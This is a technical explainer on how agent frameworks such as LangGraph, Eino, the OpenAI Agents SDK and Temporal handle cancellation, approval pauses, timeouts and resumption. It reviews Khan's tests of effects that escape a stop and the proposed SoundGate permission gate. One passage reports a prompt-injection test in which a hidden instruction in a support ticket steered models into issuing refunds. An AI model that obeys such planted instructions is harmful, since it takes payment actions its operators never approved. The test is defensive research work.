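By 4.0 s, the refund request is on its way, and none of the modes can reliably call it back:

| Mode | When the run stops | What the harness knows |
|---|---|---|
| Eino, immediate | 4.0 s | The outcome of the refund is unknown |
| Eino, after the model call | After the next model reply, which starts at about 5.0 s | The refund succeeded; the model has called the email tool, which has not run |
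| Eino, after the tool calls | About 4.9 s | The refund succeeded; the model has not called the email tool |
| OpenAI (Python), immediate | 4.0 s | The outcome of the refund is unknown |
| OpenAI (Python), after the turn | About 4.9 s | The refund succeeded; the model has not called the email tool |

Waiting for the tool is clearly best here. It costs the person 0.9 s, and the refund would almost certainly have gone through anyway.

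Eino's after-model mode works poorly here because the model call that produced the refund ended at 3.6 s. On a plain reading of the guide, Eino has to wait for the tool and then for another model reply, which the person pays for and may not want. The mode also leaves a call to the email tool without a result, though the harness can record that this tool did not run. The mode is much more useful during a reply, when the person wants to see what the model intends to do before any tool starts.

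### A ten-minute tool and a tool that deletes files

If a person presses Stop two minutes into an agent's ten-minute test run, waiting for the tool to finish takes another eight minutes. A five-second limit on the wait only delays an immediate stop by five seconds. If the tests change nothing outside the agent's own computer, stopping immediately is the better choice from the start. At worst, the tests keep using the machine, or Eino runs the whole suite again on resume.

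If the ten-minute tool is moving customer records to a new database, neither choice is good. Stopping it immediately may leave the records split between the two databases, and rerunning it may copy some of them twice. The tool needs its own safe points, for example after every hundred records, and a log of its progress. It can then respond to an immediate stop within seconds and resume later where it stopped.

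Unlike the refund, a deletion is better stopped at once. Suppose a tool is deleting 1,000 files at 100 per second, and after four seconds the person notices that it is the wrong folder. Each file has its own commit point, so 400 are gone but 600 can still be saved. Both of Eino's waiting modes and OpenAI's `after_turn` would keep the transcript complete and accurate, but they would let the tool delete the remaining files.

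Only an immediate stop can save the 600 files, and only if the tool checks for the signal between deletions. The developer has to add this check, because an ordinary Python loop that deletes files doesn't pause to wait for anything, and cancelling its task may not interrupt it. The tool should also log the name of each file it deletes, because the framework may have stopped waiting for the tool's result by the time it could return a list.

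Resuming is dangerous in this case too. If Eino treats the deletion as an unfinished task, it will run the tool again on the same folder and delete the files that were left when it was stopped. An application built on TurnLoop can prevent this by adding `WithSkipCheckpoint()` to the stop, so that Eino saves no new checkpoint, and by removing any older checkpoint with the same id.

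## LangGraph: checkpoints, pauses and cancelled runs

LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, saves an agent's progress so that a stopped run can continue later, even after a week. The run resumes at the start of the unfinished part rather than at the line of code where it stopped, so it can repeat a payment or resend an email.

### Nodes, supersteps and checkpoints

LangChain's *Graph API* describes a LangGraph agent as a graph made of state, nodes and edges. The state is the data that the agent's parts share, including the transcript. Nodes are ordinary functions that read the state, do some work and return updates to it. Edges determine which node runs next. *Fault Tolerance in LangGraph* (Long and Runkle, 2026) describes a typical agent as having one node that calls the model and another that runs the model's tool calls.

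The graph runs in rounds called supersteps. All the nodes that are ready run together, and the next superstep begins when they have finished. If the developer has supplied a checkpointer (the component that stores saved state), LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each superstep. In an example from LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a graph that runs node A and then node B produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B. The checkpoints belong to a thread, LangGraph's term for a stored conversation, and the application has to give the thread's id to continue the conversation.

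LangGraph also saves each node's output as soon as the node finishes. If three nodes look up an order, a customer and a payment in the same superstep and the payment look-up fails, only that look-up runs again on resume. These saved outputs are not full checkpoints, so a developer can't go back to one and restart the run from there.

How soon a checkpoint reaches storage depends on the durability mode:

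| Mode | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| `exit` | LangGraph saves only when the run ends, fails or pauses for a person | The same |
| `async` | LangGraph saves while the next superstep runs | The same |
| `sync` | LangGraph saves before the next superstep starts | LangGraph saves during the run, but waits for the writes only at the end |

*三种持久化模式的差异*, a Chinese tutorial on the three persistence modes, gives `async` as the default. With `exit`, a crash at 4.5 s in the refund example leaves no record of the run, even though the customer has already received the refund. LangChain describes the risk of losing a checkpoint in a crash under `async` as small.

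The JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Checkpointers* says that even with `sync`, a node can start before any checkpoint is in storage. If the program crashes before a checkpoint is stored, the thread looks exactly like one that never started. LangChain therefore advises applications that need to tell the two apart to record the task in their own database first.

### Pausing with `interrupt()`

In LangGraph, "interrupt" can refer to two different things. The function `interrupt()` is a pause that the developer writes into a node, usually to ask a person for approval. An interruption from outside, such as a Cancel button or a crash, can happen at any line of code. LangChain's hosted server also uses the name `interrupt` for its default way of cancelling a run.

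LangChain describes how the function works:

1. The node calls `interrupt()` with a question, such as "Approve this refund?"
2. The function raises a special exception, which ends the node early. LangGraph catches the exception and saves the state.
3. The application receives the question and shows it to a person. The graph can wait indefinitely for the reply.
4. The application calls the graph again with the same thread id and `Command(resume=answer)`.
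5. The node runs again from its first line. When it reaches `interrupt()`, the function returns the answer and the node continues.

`interrupt()` pauses a node by raising an exception, so ordinary error handling can cancel the pause by accident. If the developer wraps the call in code that catches every error, the exception never reaches LangGraph and the node keeps running. A refund that needed approval could then go out without it.

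LangGraph can also match an answer to the wrong question, because it pairs saved answers with the `interrupt()` calls in a node only by their order. For example, a node might ask a manager whether to issue a refund and then whether to email the customer, but skip the first question if the refund already exists. The manager approves the refund. While the second question is open, a colleague pays the refund by hand, and the manager then answers no to the email. When the node runs again, it skips the refund question, so the email question comes first and receives the manager's earlier yes, and the email is sent. LangChain therefore tells developers not to skip or reorder these calls.

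LangGraph also has static breakpoints, which pause before or after a chosen node. LangChain recommends them only for debugging.

### An email that goes out twice

Here is a node, in pseudocode, that emails a customer and then asks a colleague whether to close the case:

```text
node finish_case:
    send_email(customer, "Your refund is on its way")
    answer = interrupt("Close the case?")
    save(answer)
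```

The first time the node runs, it sends the email and pauses. When the colleague answers yes, the node starts again from the top, so it sends the email again before it receives the answer from `interrupt()` and saves it. The customer gets two identical emails, although nothing failed and nobody pressed Stop.

One solution is to move the email after the pause:

```text
node finish_case:
    answer = interrupt("Close the case?")
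    send_email(customer, "Your refund is on its way")
    save(answer)
```

Now the node reaches the email only once, after the colleague has answered. But if the colleague answers the next morning, the customer has to wait until then. Putting the email in its own node avoids the delay:

```text
node notify_customer:
    send_email(customer, "Your refund is on its way")

node ask_colleague:
    answer = interrupt("Close the case?")
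    save(answer)
```

The email goes out immediately, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint between the email and the question. On resume, only `ask_colleague` runs again. The developer has to write one more node and one more edge. The developer can instead keep a single node and put the code that sends the email in a task, a LangGraph function whose result the checkpointer saves separately. The node still starts from the top on resume, but LangGraph returns the saved result without sending the email again.

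All three solutions prevent a duplicate email when a run resumes after a normal pause. The email can still go out twice if the program crashes after sending it but before LangGraph saves the result.

The same problem can occur when a node calls another graph. If a node inside the second graph pauses, both nodes start from the beginning when the run resumes. If the outer node sent an email before calling the second graph, it sends the email again.

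A request can go out of date during a long pause. For example, someone may have refunded the customer by hand overnight. LangChain therefore advises checking prices, stock and similar facts again after the pause, before carrying out the requested action.

### Stopping a node from outside

When a run is stopped from outside, the developer can't choose where the node pauses. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, CxyZyr describes trying to let users stop an agent at any moment and continue with a new message. CxyZyr cancelled the run with Python's built-in cancellation, but the saved conversation was always missing some messages. A reply on LangChain's forum explained that LangGraph had not yet saved the running node's output, and that on resume it would return to the last completed checkpoint and run that node again.

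In the refund example, the model and the tools each have their own node. If the checkpoints reach storage promptly, an outside stop has these consequences:

| Stop at | Latest checkpoint | What runs on resume |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s or 3.3 s | The task | The model node, which writes a new reply |
| 4.0 s or 4.5 s | The task, the text and the refund call, with no result | The tools node, which calls the refund tool again |
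| 4.95 s | The task, the text, the refund call and its result | The model node, which can go on to the email |

In the first row, only some text and model time are lost. In the second, the customer probably receives $80, unless the payment service detects the repeat. Tests of LangGraph have measured repeated effects of this kind.

Sending a new message doesn't solve the problem either. LangGraph adds the message to the saved state and starts from the graph's entry point, which in this agent is the model node. That leaves an unanswered tool call in the transcript, so the application has to repair the state first. LangGraph's `update_state` function can do this:

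```python
graph.update_state(
    config,
    {"messages": [stand_in_result, new_message]},
    as_node="tools",
)
graph.invoke(None, config)
```

Here `stand_in_result` answers the refund call and describes its outcome as unknown. Setting `as_node="tools"` makes LangGraph treat the update as the output of the tools node, so the model node runs next instead of the refund tool.

Restarting from an older checkpoint is riskier. LangGraph's replay feature, also called time travel, repeats every node after that checkpoint, including those that finished successfully. If a developer replays the run from before the refund to find out why the email was wrong, the agent may issue a real refund.

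### Cancelling a run on LangChain's server

LangChain also sells a hosted server for LangGraph agents, LangSmith Deployment, which has its own cancel request. LangChain's *How to cancel a run* describes two versions of this request. The default, `interrupt`, stops the worker (the server process executing the run), marks the run as `interrupted` and keeps its record and checkpoints. The other, `rollback`, stops the run and then deletes its record and checkpoints.

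By default, the cancellation request returns before the run has stopped, so a status check immediately afterwards can still show `running`. With `wait=True`, it returns only after the cancellation is complete. LangChain doesn't specify what happens to a request that a tool has already sent to another company, so the refund's outcome can be unknown even after the run is cancelled.

With `on_disconnect="cancel"`, the server cancels a run when the client disconnects, for example because the user closed the app. A bulk request can cancel every run with a given status across all threads in the deployment, so connecting it to one user's Stop button would also cancel other users' runs.

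### When a second message arrives during a run

People often send another message before an agent has finished. LangChain calls this double texting, and its hosted server has four ways to handle it, which the open-source framework lacks:

| Strategy | First run | Second message | What the thread keeps from the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Continues | The server refuses it | Everything |
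| Enqueue (default) | Continues | Waits until the first run ends | Everything |
| Interrupt | Stops | Starts a new run from the saved state | The original message and the progress saved before the stop |
| Rollback | Stops | Starts a new run as if the first had never happened | Nothing, not even the original message |

The default, enqueue, is a poor way to stop an agent. If the person writes "don't issue the refund" at 3.3 s, the message waits while the agent issues the refund and sends the email. A product that uses enqueue therefore needs a separate Cancel button.

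LangChain's *Interrupt concurrent* shows the interrupt strategy with two questions about the weather. A user asks about San Francisco and, two seconds later, about New York. The first question, its search call and the search result remain in the thread. The model answers only the question about New York, and the server keeps the first run's record with the status `interrupted`.

This case was easy because the search had already returned when the second question arrived. LangChain warns that a tool call may have started but not finished, in which case the developer may need to handle or remove it. Removing a search call is harmless, but an unfinished refund call needs a placeholder result instead.

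With rollback, the thread keeps only the second question and its answer. According to LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent*, the server deletes the first run completely and nobody can restart it. That suits a weather question the user no longer cares about.

In the refund example, suppose the person adds "also tell them it takes five days" at 4.5 s. Rollback deletes the original task, the record of the refund call and the checkpoints, so the model receives a message about "them" with no mention of the order or customer. The person will probably repeat the whole request, and the agent will then issue a second refund. The payment company still has a record of the first, but the agent has no reason to look for it.

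Rollback can delete the LangGraph server's own records, but it can't recall an email or reverse a refund. It also doesn't clear a key/value cache that the program has kept. LangChain's cancellation guide recommends rollback when the developer wants to "fully discard a run and its effects", which is wrong for effects outside LangGraph. An agent that can change anything outside LangGraph should use the interrupt strategy or keep its own log of effects where rollback can't delete it.

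### Draining a run

In 2026, LangChain documented draining, a gentler way to stop a graph from outside. It is available from LangGraph 1.2 in Python and 1.4.0 in JavaScript. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, the application passes a `RunControl` object to the graph and calls the object's `request_drain()` method to request a stop. LangGraph then finishes the current superstep, saves a checkpoint and raises a `GraphDrained` error.

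In the refund example, a drain requested at 3.3 s should take effect at about 3.6 s, before the refund tool starts. One requested at 4.0 s takes effect at about 4.9 s, with the refund's result in the checkpoint. This resembles Eino's combination of its two waiting modes, but a drain has no time limit of its own, so if a tool hangs, the drain waits for it. LangChain advises adding a timeout and then cancelling the work by force, which can again leave a node unfinished. A node with a long job can also check for a drain request and stop early.

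LangChain designed draining mainly for servers that have to shut down, for example to install an update. The application later resumes the work by calling the graph with no new input. After a person presses Stop at 3.3 s to prevent the refund, that same call would issue it unless the application first adds a result to the transcript recording that the refund tool did not run.

If the graph finishes during the superstep in which the drain request arrives, it returns normally without raising an error. The application can check `drain_requested` to see whether someone requested a stop. Each run needs a new `RunControl`, according to LangChain's *RunControl*.

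### Timeouts that repeat a payment

The same versions of LangGraph let developers limit how long a node may run, though in Python only for asynchronous nodes. When the limit expires, LangGraph cancels the attempt, discards its updates to the state and raises a timeout error. If the node also has a retry policy, LangGraph by default retries after a timeout, for up to three attempts in total, as LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes.

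With a one-second limit, retries could triple the $40 refund. The refund goes through half a second after the tool starts, but the result takes 1.2 s to arrive, so each attempt pays the customer and then times out. After three attempts, the customer has $120 and the graph has recorded only a failure. A drain request after the first payment would not prevent the other two, because draining lets a node use up its retries before it stops.

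A longer limit makes this less likely, but a slow response from the payment company could still cause it. It is safer to leave automatic retries off for this node, or to make a repeated request harmless.

### Making a second attempt safe

LangChain's main remedy is an idempotency key. The JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Fault tolerance* explains that a node can run more than once, so the key must be stored before the payment request goes out. If the node creates a random key, pays the customer and crashes before returning, the key is lost. The second attempt creates a new key, and the payment service treats the request as a new payment.

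To avoid this, the developer can derive the key from something already in the saved state, such as the order number, so every attempt produces the same key. Alternatively, an earlier node can create a random key and save it. LangChain recommends `sync` durability for the second method, but in JavaScript that mode doesn't wait for the save before the next node starts, so a crash before the save finishes could still lose the key.

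With the first method, a key based only on the order number could block a legitimate second refund on the same order, perhaps for another item. The tool call's id avoids that problem and stays the same after an ordinary resume, but after a rollback the model writes a new call with a new id. The refund request's number in the company's support system would work in both cases, as long as the payment service honours the key.

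LangChain tells developers to treat a missing reply as an unknown outcome, even when they use a key, and to ask the provider for the operation's status. This requires extra code for each service the agent uses.

Developers have to write code to reverse unwanted effects that have already happened. Long and Runkle give the example of an agent that reserves a seat, takes payment and issues a ticket. If a step still fails after its retries, an error handler sends the graph to a node named `compensate`, which cancels the completed steps in reverse order. LangGraph records that it has moved to the handler, so a crash during the clean-up doesn't restart the original step. LangChain describes these handlers only for failures, so they may not run after someone cancels an agent.

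Long and Runkle correctly write that the clean-up should include the failed step, because its outcome is unknown, but their published code leaves it out. If the payment step fails, the handler records it as `FAILED:process_payment`, while the `compensate` node looks for the exact entry `process_payment`, so it does not reverse the payment. If the payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, the customer would have paid for a seat that the agent then released. Correcting the name would not be enough, because the payment reference is added to the state only when the payment step returns normally. The clean-up code needs another way to find the payment, such as a key that the agent saved before charging the customer.

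## Six agent frameworks tested on whether a stop holds

A framework can report that a run has stopped and then let one of its tools make a payment. In *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), Khan tested six agent frameworks for this and several related faults, and all six failed at least one test. What happened after a cancellation depended mainly on how the programming language runs the tool, which the person pressing Stop can't see.

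### The frameworks and the four rules

| Framework | Version | How it organises work |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | 1.2.7 | Graph nodes that run in rounds |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | 1.4.7 | The same |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | 0.14.23 | Steps that respond to events |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 1.10.0 | Messages that can go to several handlers at once |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (Python) | 0.17.7 | Several tool calls in one model reply |
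| CrewAI | 1.15.1 | Agents with assigned roles and tasks |

Khan chose these frameworks to cover different designs, not for their popularity, and left out hosted services because outsiders can't run and inspect them locally. The tests hold each framework to four rules:

1. **Approval.** While a run waits for a person's decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. **Rejection.** A rejected action never takes effect.
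3. **Resume.** Each intended effect happens at most once, even if the run pauses and continues.
4. **Cancellation and timeouts.** Once the caller has learned of the stop, the run has no further effects.

All four rules apply at the commit point. They cover only what must not happen, so a framework that never ran any tool would pass.

The tests use no language model, because whether a framework stops a tool depends on the framework's code, and a model would only make the results vary from run to run. Each test is a small fixed program in which a tool's "effect" is a new entry in a log, and the entry's position shows whether the effect came before or after the stop. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three separate computing environments. Tests like these can prove that a fault exists, but they can't measure how often it occurs in practice.

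### Late effects after a cancellation

| Framework | Asynchronous tool | Tool on a worker thread |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Stopped | Late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Stopped | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Stopped | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No result | Late effect |
| CrewAI | No result | Late effect |
| LangGraph.js | Late effect | Does not apply |

An asynchronous Python function gives up control whenever it waits for something, such as a reply from a database. If the program cancels the function during that wait, Python raises an error at that point in the function, and the lines after the wait never run.

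A tool written as an ordinary Python function would freeze the rest of the agent until it finished, so frameworks often run it on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. Python has no comparable way to interrupt a thread from outside, so the framework can stop waiting for the tool but can't end it.

JavaScript's asynchronous functions also give up control while they wait, but nothing outside can interrupt them, so an abort signal works only if the code checks for it.

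Here is an invented refund tool that first looks up the order, which takes one second, and then sends the refund:

| Time | Asynchronous Python | Python worker thread | Asynchronous JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The look-up starts | The look-up starts | The look-up starts |
| 0.4 s | The person presses Stop, and Python raises an error inside the tool | The person presses Stop, and the framework stops waiting for the thread | The person presses Stop, and the framework sets the abort signal |
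| 0.5 s | The person reads "stopped" | The person reads "stopped" | The person reads "stopped" |
| 1.0 s | Nothing happens, because the tool has ended | The look-up finishes and the tool sends the refund | The look-up finishes and the tool sends the refund |

In Python, the difference between the first two columns can depend on whether the developer wrote `async def` or `def`. The OpenAI Agents SDK runs ordinary functions on worker threads by default, so one agent can have some tools that stop cleanly and others that don't. LlamaIndex's own cancellation function, `cancel_run`, doesn't stop code running on a worker thread either.

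In these results, "stopped" means only that ending the tool prevented its effect. This worked because the effect happened inside the test program. Clean cancellation prevents only the steps the tool has not yet run. In the $40 refund example, cancelling an asynchronous Python tool at 4.0 s would end the tool but not the request it had already sent.

A developer who has to use synchronous code can run it in a child process instead of a thread, because the harness can kill a process. For JavaScript tools, the simplest improvement is to check the abort signal immediately before each effect.

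### Deadlines that pass while the tool keeps running

A timeout is a stop that the program requests by itself, and the frameworks handled it in more varied ways:

| Framework | What happened at the deadline |
|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) and Microsoft Agent Framework | Neither had its own time limit for a run; with a limit set in the surrounding program, there was a late effect |
| LangGraph.js | The caller learned of a timeout, and the effect followed |
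| LlamaIndex Workflows | No late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Asynchronous tools stopped; the SDK refused to put a time limit on a synchronous tool |
| CrewAI | The caller waited past the deadline, the effect happened, and only then did the timeout error appear |

LangGraph's limit on a single node is a separate feature, and these results don't cover it.

The OpenAI Agents SDK has the safest response to a time limit it can't enforce. It rejects a time limit on a synchronous tool when the developer defines the tool, before any customer is affected. OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese edition of the SDK's guide to tools, confirms that only asynchronous function tools can have a time limit. Even with this check, a synchronous tool can still take effect after a person cancels the run.

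After a timeout, the SDK's default message to the model gives only the tool's name and the number of seconds. OpenAI lets developers replace the message, and for any tool with outside effects the new text should describe the outcome as unknown.

CrewAI technically passes the fourth rule, because the effect comes before the report of the timeout. With a one-second limit on the refund tool, the deadline would pass at 4.7 s and the error would appear at about 4.9 s, after the refund at 4.2 s. But the report is still misleading, because a person who reads "timed out" could reasonably conclude that the customer has not been paid.

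Pydantic AI accepts time limits on synchronous tools, but according to Pydantic's *Timeouts*, the worker thread runs to completion after the deadline. Meanwhile, the model receives "Timed out after N seconds" and may retry the call. If a refund tool is slow, the model could start a second refund while the first is still running. Developers who read the manual can avoid this, but refusing time limits on synchronous tools also protects those who don't.

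### Effects that repeat on resume

The third rule concerns an agent that acts, pauses for approval and then continues. Khan's test placed an effect and an approval request in the same node or step, approved the request and counted the effects. Both versions of LangGraph produced two effects because they restart an interrupted node from its first line.

LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK all passed the test. LlamaIndex restores a record of which steps have finished, while the other two save completed results and reuse them. Microsoft's framework also passed when a new process loaded the saved state. CrewAI has no result because it couldn't save the state of a crew with tools.

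These results are for a normal pause. A crash can cause repeats in a different way, as Khan found in LangGraph's `sync` durability mode. When a node finishes, LangGraph has to save the node's output and then the next checkpoint. The tested version handed both saves to a shared pool of threads without fixing their order. When the program crashed between the two saves, one machine repeated the node and its effects on resume, while another resumed correctly after a crash at the same point. Several other developers reproduced the repeated effect. Contributors have proposed three code changes that would always save the output first.

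A developer who tests crash recovery on a laptop could therefore get a clean result and still see duplicate payments on a server.

### Actions that run while another waits for approval

Suppose one model reply contains two tool calls, one to refund $40 and one to email the customer that the money is on its way. The developer requires approval for the refund but not for the email. The email can go out while the refund waits for approval, so if the reviewer then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told that the money is coming.

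Khan calls this a sibling leak and found it in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

To find out which actions escape a stop, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph graphs, each with three to eight nodes, including one approval request and one to three nodes with effects.

| Position of the effect | Effects that happened during the pause |
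|---|---|
| In the same round as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

An approval request stops LangGraph from starting another round, but everything already scheduled for the current round still runs. Answering faster doesn't help, because the round finishes before the application can receive the person's decision. In one demonstration, a real web request reached a local server 512 ms before a scripted rejection. In another test, already scheduled work still ran in all 20 trials at each of five pause lengths, from zero to two seconds.

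The random graphs also suggest putting every action that depends on an approval after it on the same branch, as a simple precaution, so that the action waits for the approval. In the email example, the email should follow the refund anyway, since it reports the refund's result.

Khan then let live models choose the tool calls. Each task offered one consequential tool and two that only read data. If the model called the consequential tool and a read-only tool in the same reply, a LangGraph graph ran the consequential action alongside an approval request. Without any repair, the action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

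| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |

The consequential action ran during the pause every time a model made the triggering combination of calls. The test's design almost guaranteed this, because the graph put the approval request and the action on separate branches. A developer who wants approval for a refund would normally put the request before the refund on the same branch, which worked in the random graphs. With that arrangement and the same model replies, only the harmless look-ups would have run during the pause.

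The 215 runs therefore show how often these models combined the calls on three tasks that tend to provoke it, but they are weaker evidence about the risk to an ordinary approval request. The more realistic danger is a reply that contains two consequential actions when the approval covers only one.

### How often models make such calls together

Across a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o combined the consequential call with a read-only one in 14% of the runs that used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The service that carried the request to the model also affected the result. Llama 3.3 almost never combined the calls through OpenRouter, but did so in 64 of 769 runs through Together AI. On OpenRouter, it still called one tool at a time when Khan removed the dangerous tool from the task, so caution doesn't explain its low rate there.

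These tasks were Khan's own, so a further test used τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information first and then made consequential calls one at a time. None of the 71 groups of tool calls that included a consequential call also included a read-only one. GPT-4o put two or more consequential calls together in 9 of its 52 groups, and Claude never did.

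Khan wrote five tasks that plainly asked for two separate actions, such as deploying a new version of a program and notifying the team, and ran each 100 times. On these tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o issued both consequential calls in one reply in all 500 runs. If only the deployment needed approval, the team could read about the new version before anyone had decided whether to release it.

GPT-4o usually issued consequential actions separately, even when a task needed more than one. The benchmark's own solutions include at least two such actions in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. One likely reason is that a customer-service agent learns what the customer wants over several messages, whereas the deploy-and-notify task states both actions at the start.

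Khan accepts that the fault is rare in everyday work and calls it "latent". That is a fair reading of the benchmark, but all 500 runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they provide little evidence about how current models handle the same tasks.

An attacker can make the combination more likely. Khan gave models a support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o called the refund tool together with look-ups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The test again ran the refund alongside its approval request, so it measures how easily the ticket steered each model, not how well a properly placed approval would hold.

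### Thirteen public reports

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers for users who had met the same faults. The search found 13 direct reports in the trackers for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex:

| Fault | Reports |
|---|---|
| Work repeated on resume | 6 |
| Parallel approval requests handled wrongly | 5 |
| Work that continued after a cancellation | 2 |

The two cancellation reports describe a LangGraph subgraph that didn't stop and a LlamaIndex handler that ran to its end after a cancellation or timeout. LlamaIndex had passed the timeout test, so a pass on the small program that Khan ran may not extend to every workflow a developer can build.

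None of the 13 reports describes an action that took effect while a person was deciding whether to approve it. The five reports about parallel approvals concern answers that LangGraph lost or sent to the wrong request. They are evidence that LangGraph handles parallel pauses poorly, but not for the more serious claim that users have suffered unwanted effects as a result. Khan acknowledges this limit and suggests that people may never learn that the action came before their decision. That is possible, but the reports can't confirm it.

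The count of 13 also can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows the total number of runs. A framework with more users and a busier tracker will produce more reports.

### What Temporal fixes

People often advise developers who worry about repeated effects to use a durable-execution engine, which records a program's progress so it can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, one widely used engine. In Temporal, a workflow is the code that decides what happens next, and an activity is a function that does outside work, much like an agent's tool.

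Temporal records the result of every completed activity. After a restart, it reruns the workflow code from the beginning but reuses the recorded results. In the test, an activity had its effect before the workflow paused for approval. Khan then shut down the worker process and started a new one, which replayed the whole history without repeating the effect.

The record protects only work that has been reported to Temporal as finished. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, Temporal doesn't directly detect when a worker crashes after starting an activity. It waits for the activity's time limit to expire and then retries if the retry policy allows it. If the worker crashes just after the payment company makes the $40 refund, the retry can issue the refund again. Khan's tests don't cover this case because they turned retries off to keep retries from affecting the results.

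Cancellation in Temporal depends on heartbeats, which are short progress reports that a running activity sends to the Temporal server. The server can pass on a cancellation only in response to a heartbeat, so an activity that sends no heartbeats never receives the cancellation. The PHP edition of Temporal's *Cancel a Workflow* adds that the developer has to set a heartbeat timeout, the longest gap allowed between heartbeats.

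In the test, a blocking activity without heartbeats still took effect after the caller had been notified of the cancellation. The same activity with heartbeats detected the request and ended without any effect.

Heartbeats suit long jobs with many small effects. A tool that deletes 1,000 files could send a heartbeat after each file and stop as soon as it receives the cancellation. Heartbeats are much less useful for a refund, where a single request has the whole effect and can't be recalled once sent.

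Even an activity that sends heartbeats can catch the cancellation and continue. Temporal sends the cancellation request only once, so pressing Stop again doesn't repeat it. The workflow can wait until the activity has accepted the cancellation or proceed immediately. Waiting is better for a Stop button if the screen will display "stopped".

Two of the faults still occurred on Temporal. Activities had effects after a timeout, and an activity could act while a parallel branch waited for approval. Khan doesn't count the second as a broken guarantee, because nothing in Temporal suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

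### SoundGate, a gate in front of every effect

Khan's proposed fix is SoundGate, a small separate program that each tool must call for permission immediately before it acts. The framework can still run branches in parallel, restart nodes and leave threads behind, as long as none of them can act without the gate's permission.

In the refund example, the tool would send SoundGate the id of the run, a key that names the effect, such as `refund:A-1001`, and a note of whether it needs approval. The gate then makes four checks in order:

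1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this key in this run, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides. Otherwise it releases it.

The tool sends the refund only if the gate releases it. A hold affects only that refund, so other branches can keep reading data and calling the model.

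This prevents the late refund in the timeline above. The worker thread keeps running after the person cancels the run at 0.4 s. When it finishes its look-up at 1.0 s, it requests permission to issue the refund and receives a refusal because the run has been cancelled.

SoundGate blocked every fault that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and no effect got past it in the 1,200 live-model runs. The Python code that connects a tool to the gate is 22 lines long, and the frameworks' code did not need to change. In 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 ms to each.

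Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall a request once it has been released, so a refund released at 3.7 s still goes through if the person presses Stop at 4.0 s. The gate shortens the period in which a stop can fail, from the tool's whole running time to the time between permission and the commit point.

A crash in that period leaves the outcome unknown. If the tool crashes after receiving permission, the gate refuses a second attempt in the same run, whether or not the refund was sent. If it wasn't sent, the customer is never paid. Khan's wrapper treats every refusal as "effect not performed", which would be false if the refund had been sent before the crash. For a duplicate, the harness should instead tell the model that the gate allowed an earlier attempt and that the model needs to check the result.

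Duplicate protection also applies only within one run. If the person stops the run at 4.5 s and asks for the refund again, many applications will start a new run with a new id. SoundGate will then treat the second refund as a new effect and release it, and the customer will receive $80. Preventing this requires a key that the payment company recognises across runs.

Stopping one run may not be enough when several agents share data. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a smart-home system in which a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. Blocking the planner's output after the assistant had read it prevented none of the 13 unwanted lamp commands that followed. A gate could refuse those commands only if something first identified the assistant's run as affected and cancelled it too.

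### Objections and replies

Khan agrees that the frameworks never explicitly promised to follow the four rules and that the contract is only implied. Khan therefore describes the results as a mismatch between expectations and behaviour, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs. The evidence for the expectation includes function names, LangGraph's description of pausing "graph execution", and an issue in which a LangGraph maintainer records that support for several pending approvals is missing.

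That reply is convincing for cancellation. Even if the framework promised nothing, a person who reads "stopped" will act on it, so a refund that follows does real harm. The reply is weaker for approval pauses. Khan argues that someone who requires approval for a refund expects that refund to wait, but the random graphs show that it does wait if it comes after the approval request. The actions that leak through are others in the same round, and a developer who chose not to require approval for an email may not expect it to wait.

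A second objection is that Khan wrote the rules, built the tests and then tested a remedy designed to satisfy those rules. Khan replies that the framework results don't depend on the remedy, and has released the test programs and raw logs so others can repeat the work. Several outside developers have also reproduced the LangGraph crash fault, and Pydantic documents the same problem with worker threads.

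The evidence for SoundGate itself comes only from its author, but the checks are unusually thorough. Khan proved that a mathematical model of the gate's decisions follows the gate's rules, then compared the model with the real program over 12 million random operations and found no difference. The work exposed two bugs that earlier testing had missed. One let a tool release a held effect by resubmitting it without the approval flag, and a person's approval would then release it a second time. The tests used harmless local effects, so they don't show that the gate suits real payment systems.

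The third objection matters most in practice. The gate can't stop a tool that doesn't request permission, so a developer who forgets to add the request to even one tool leaves that tool uncontrolled. It also seems contradictory to rely on tools to wait for the gate when they didn't wait for the framework. Khan answers that the request is part of the tool's own code, on the line before the effect. A framework may run that code at the wrong time or twice, but the effect still comes after the gate's response.

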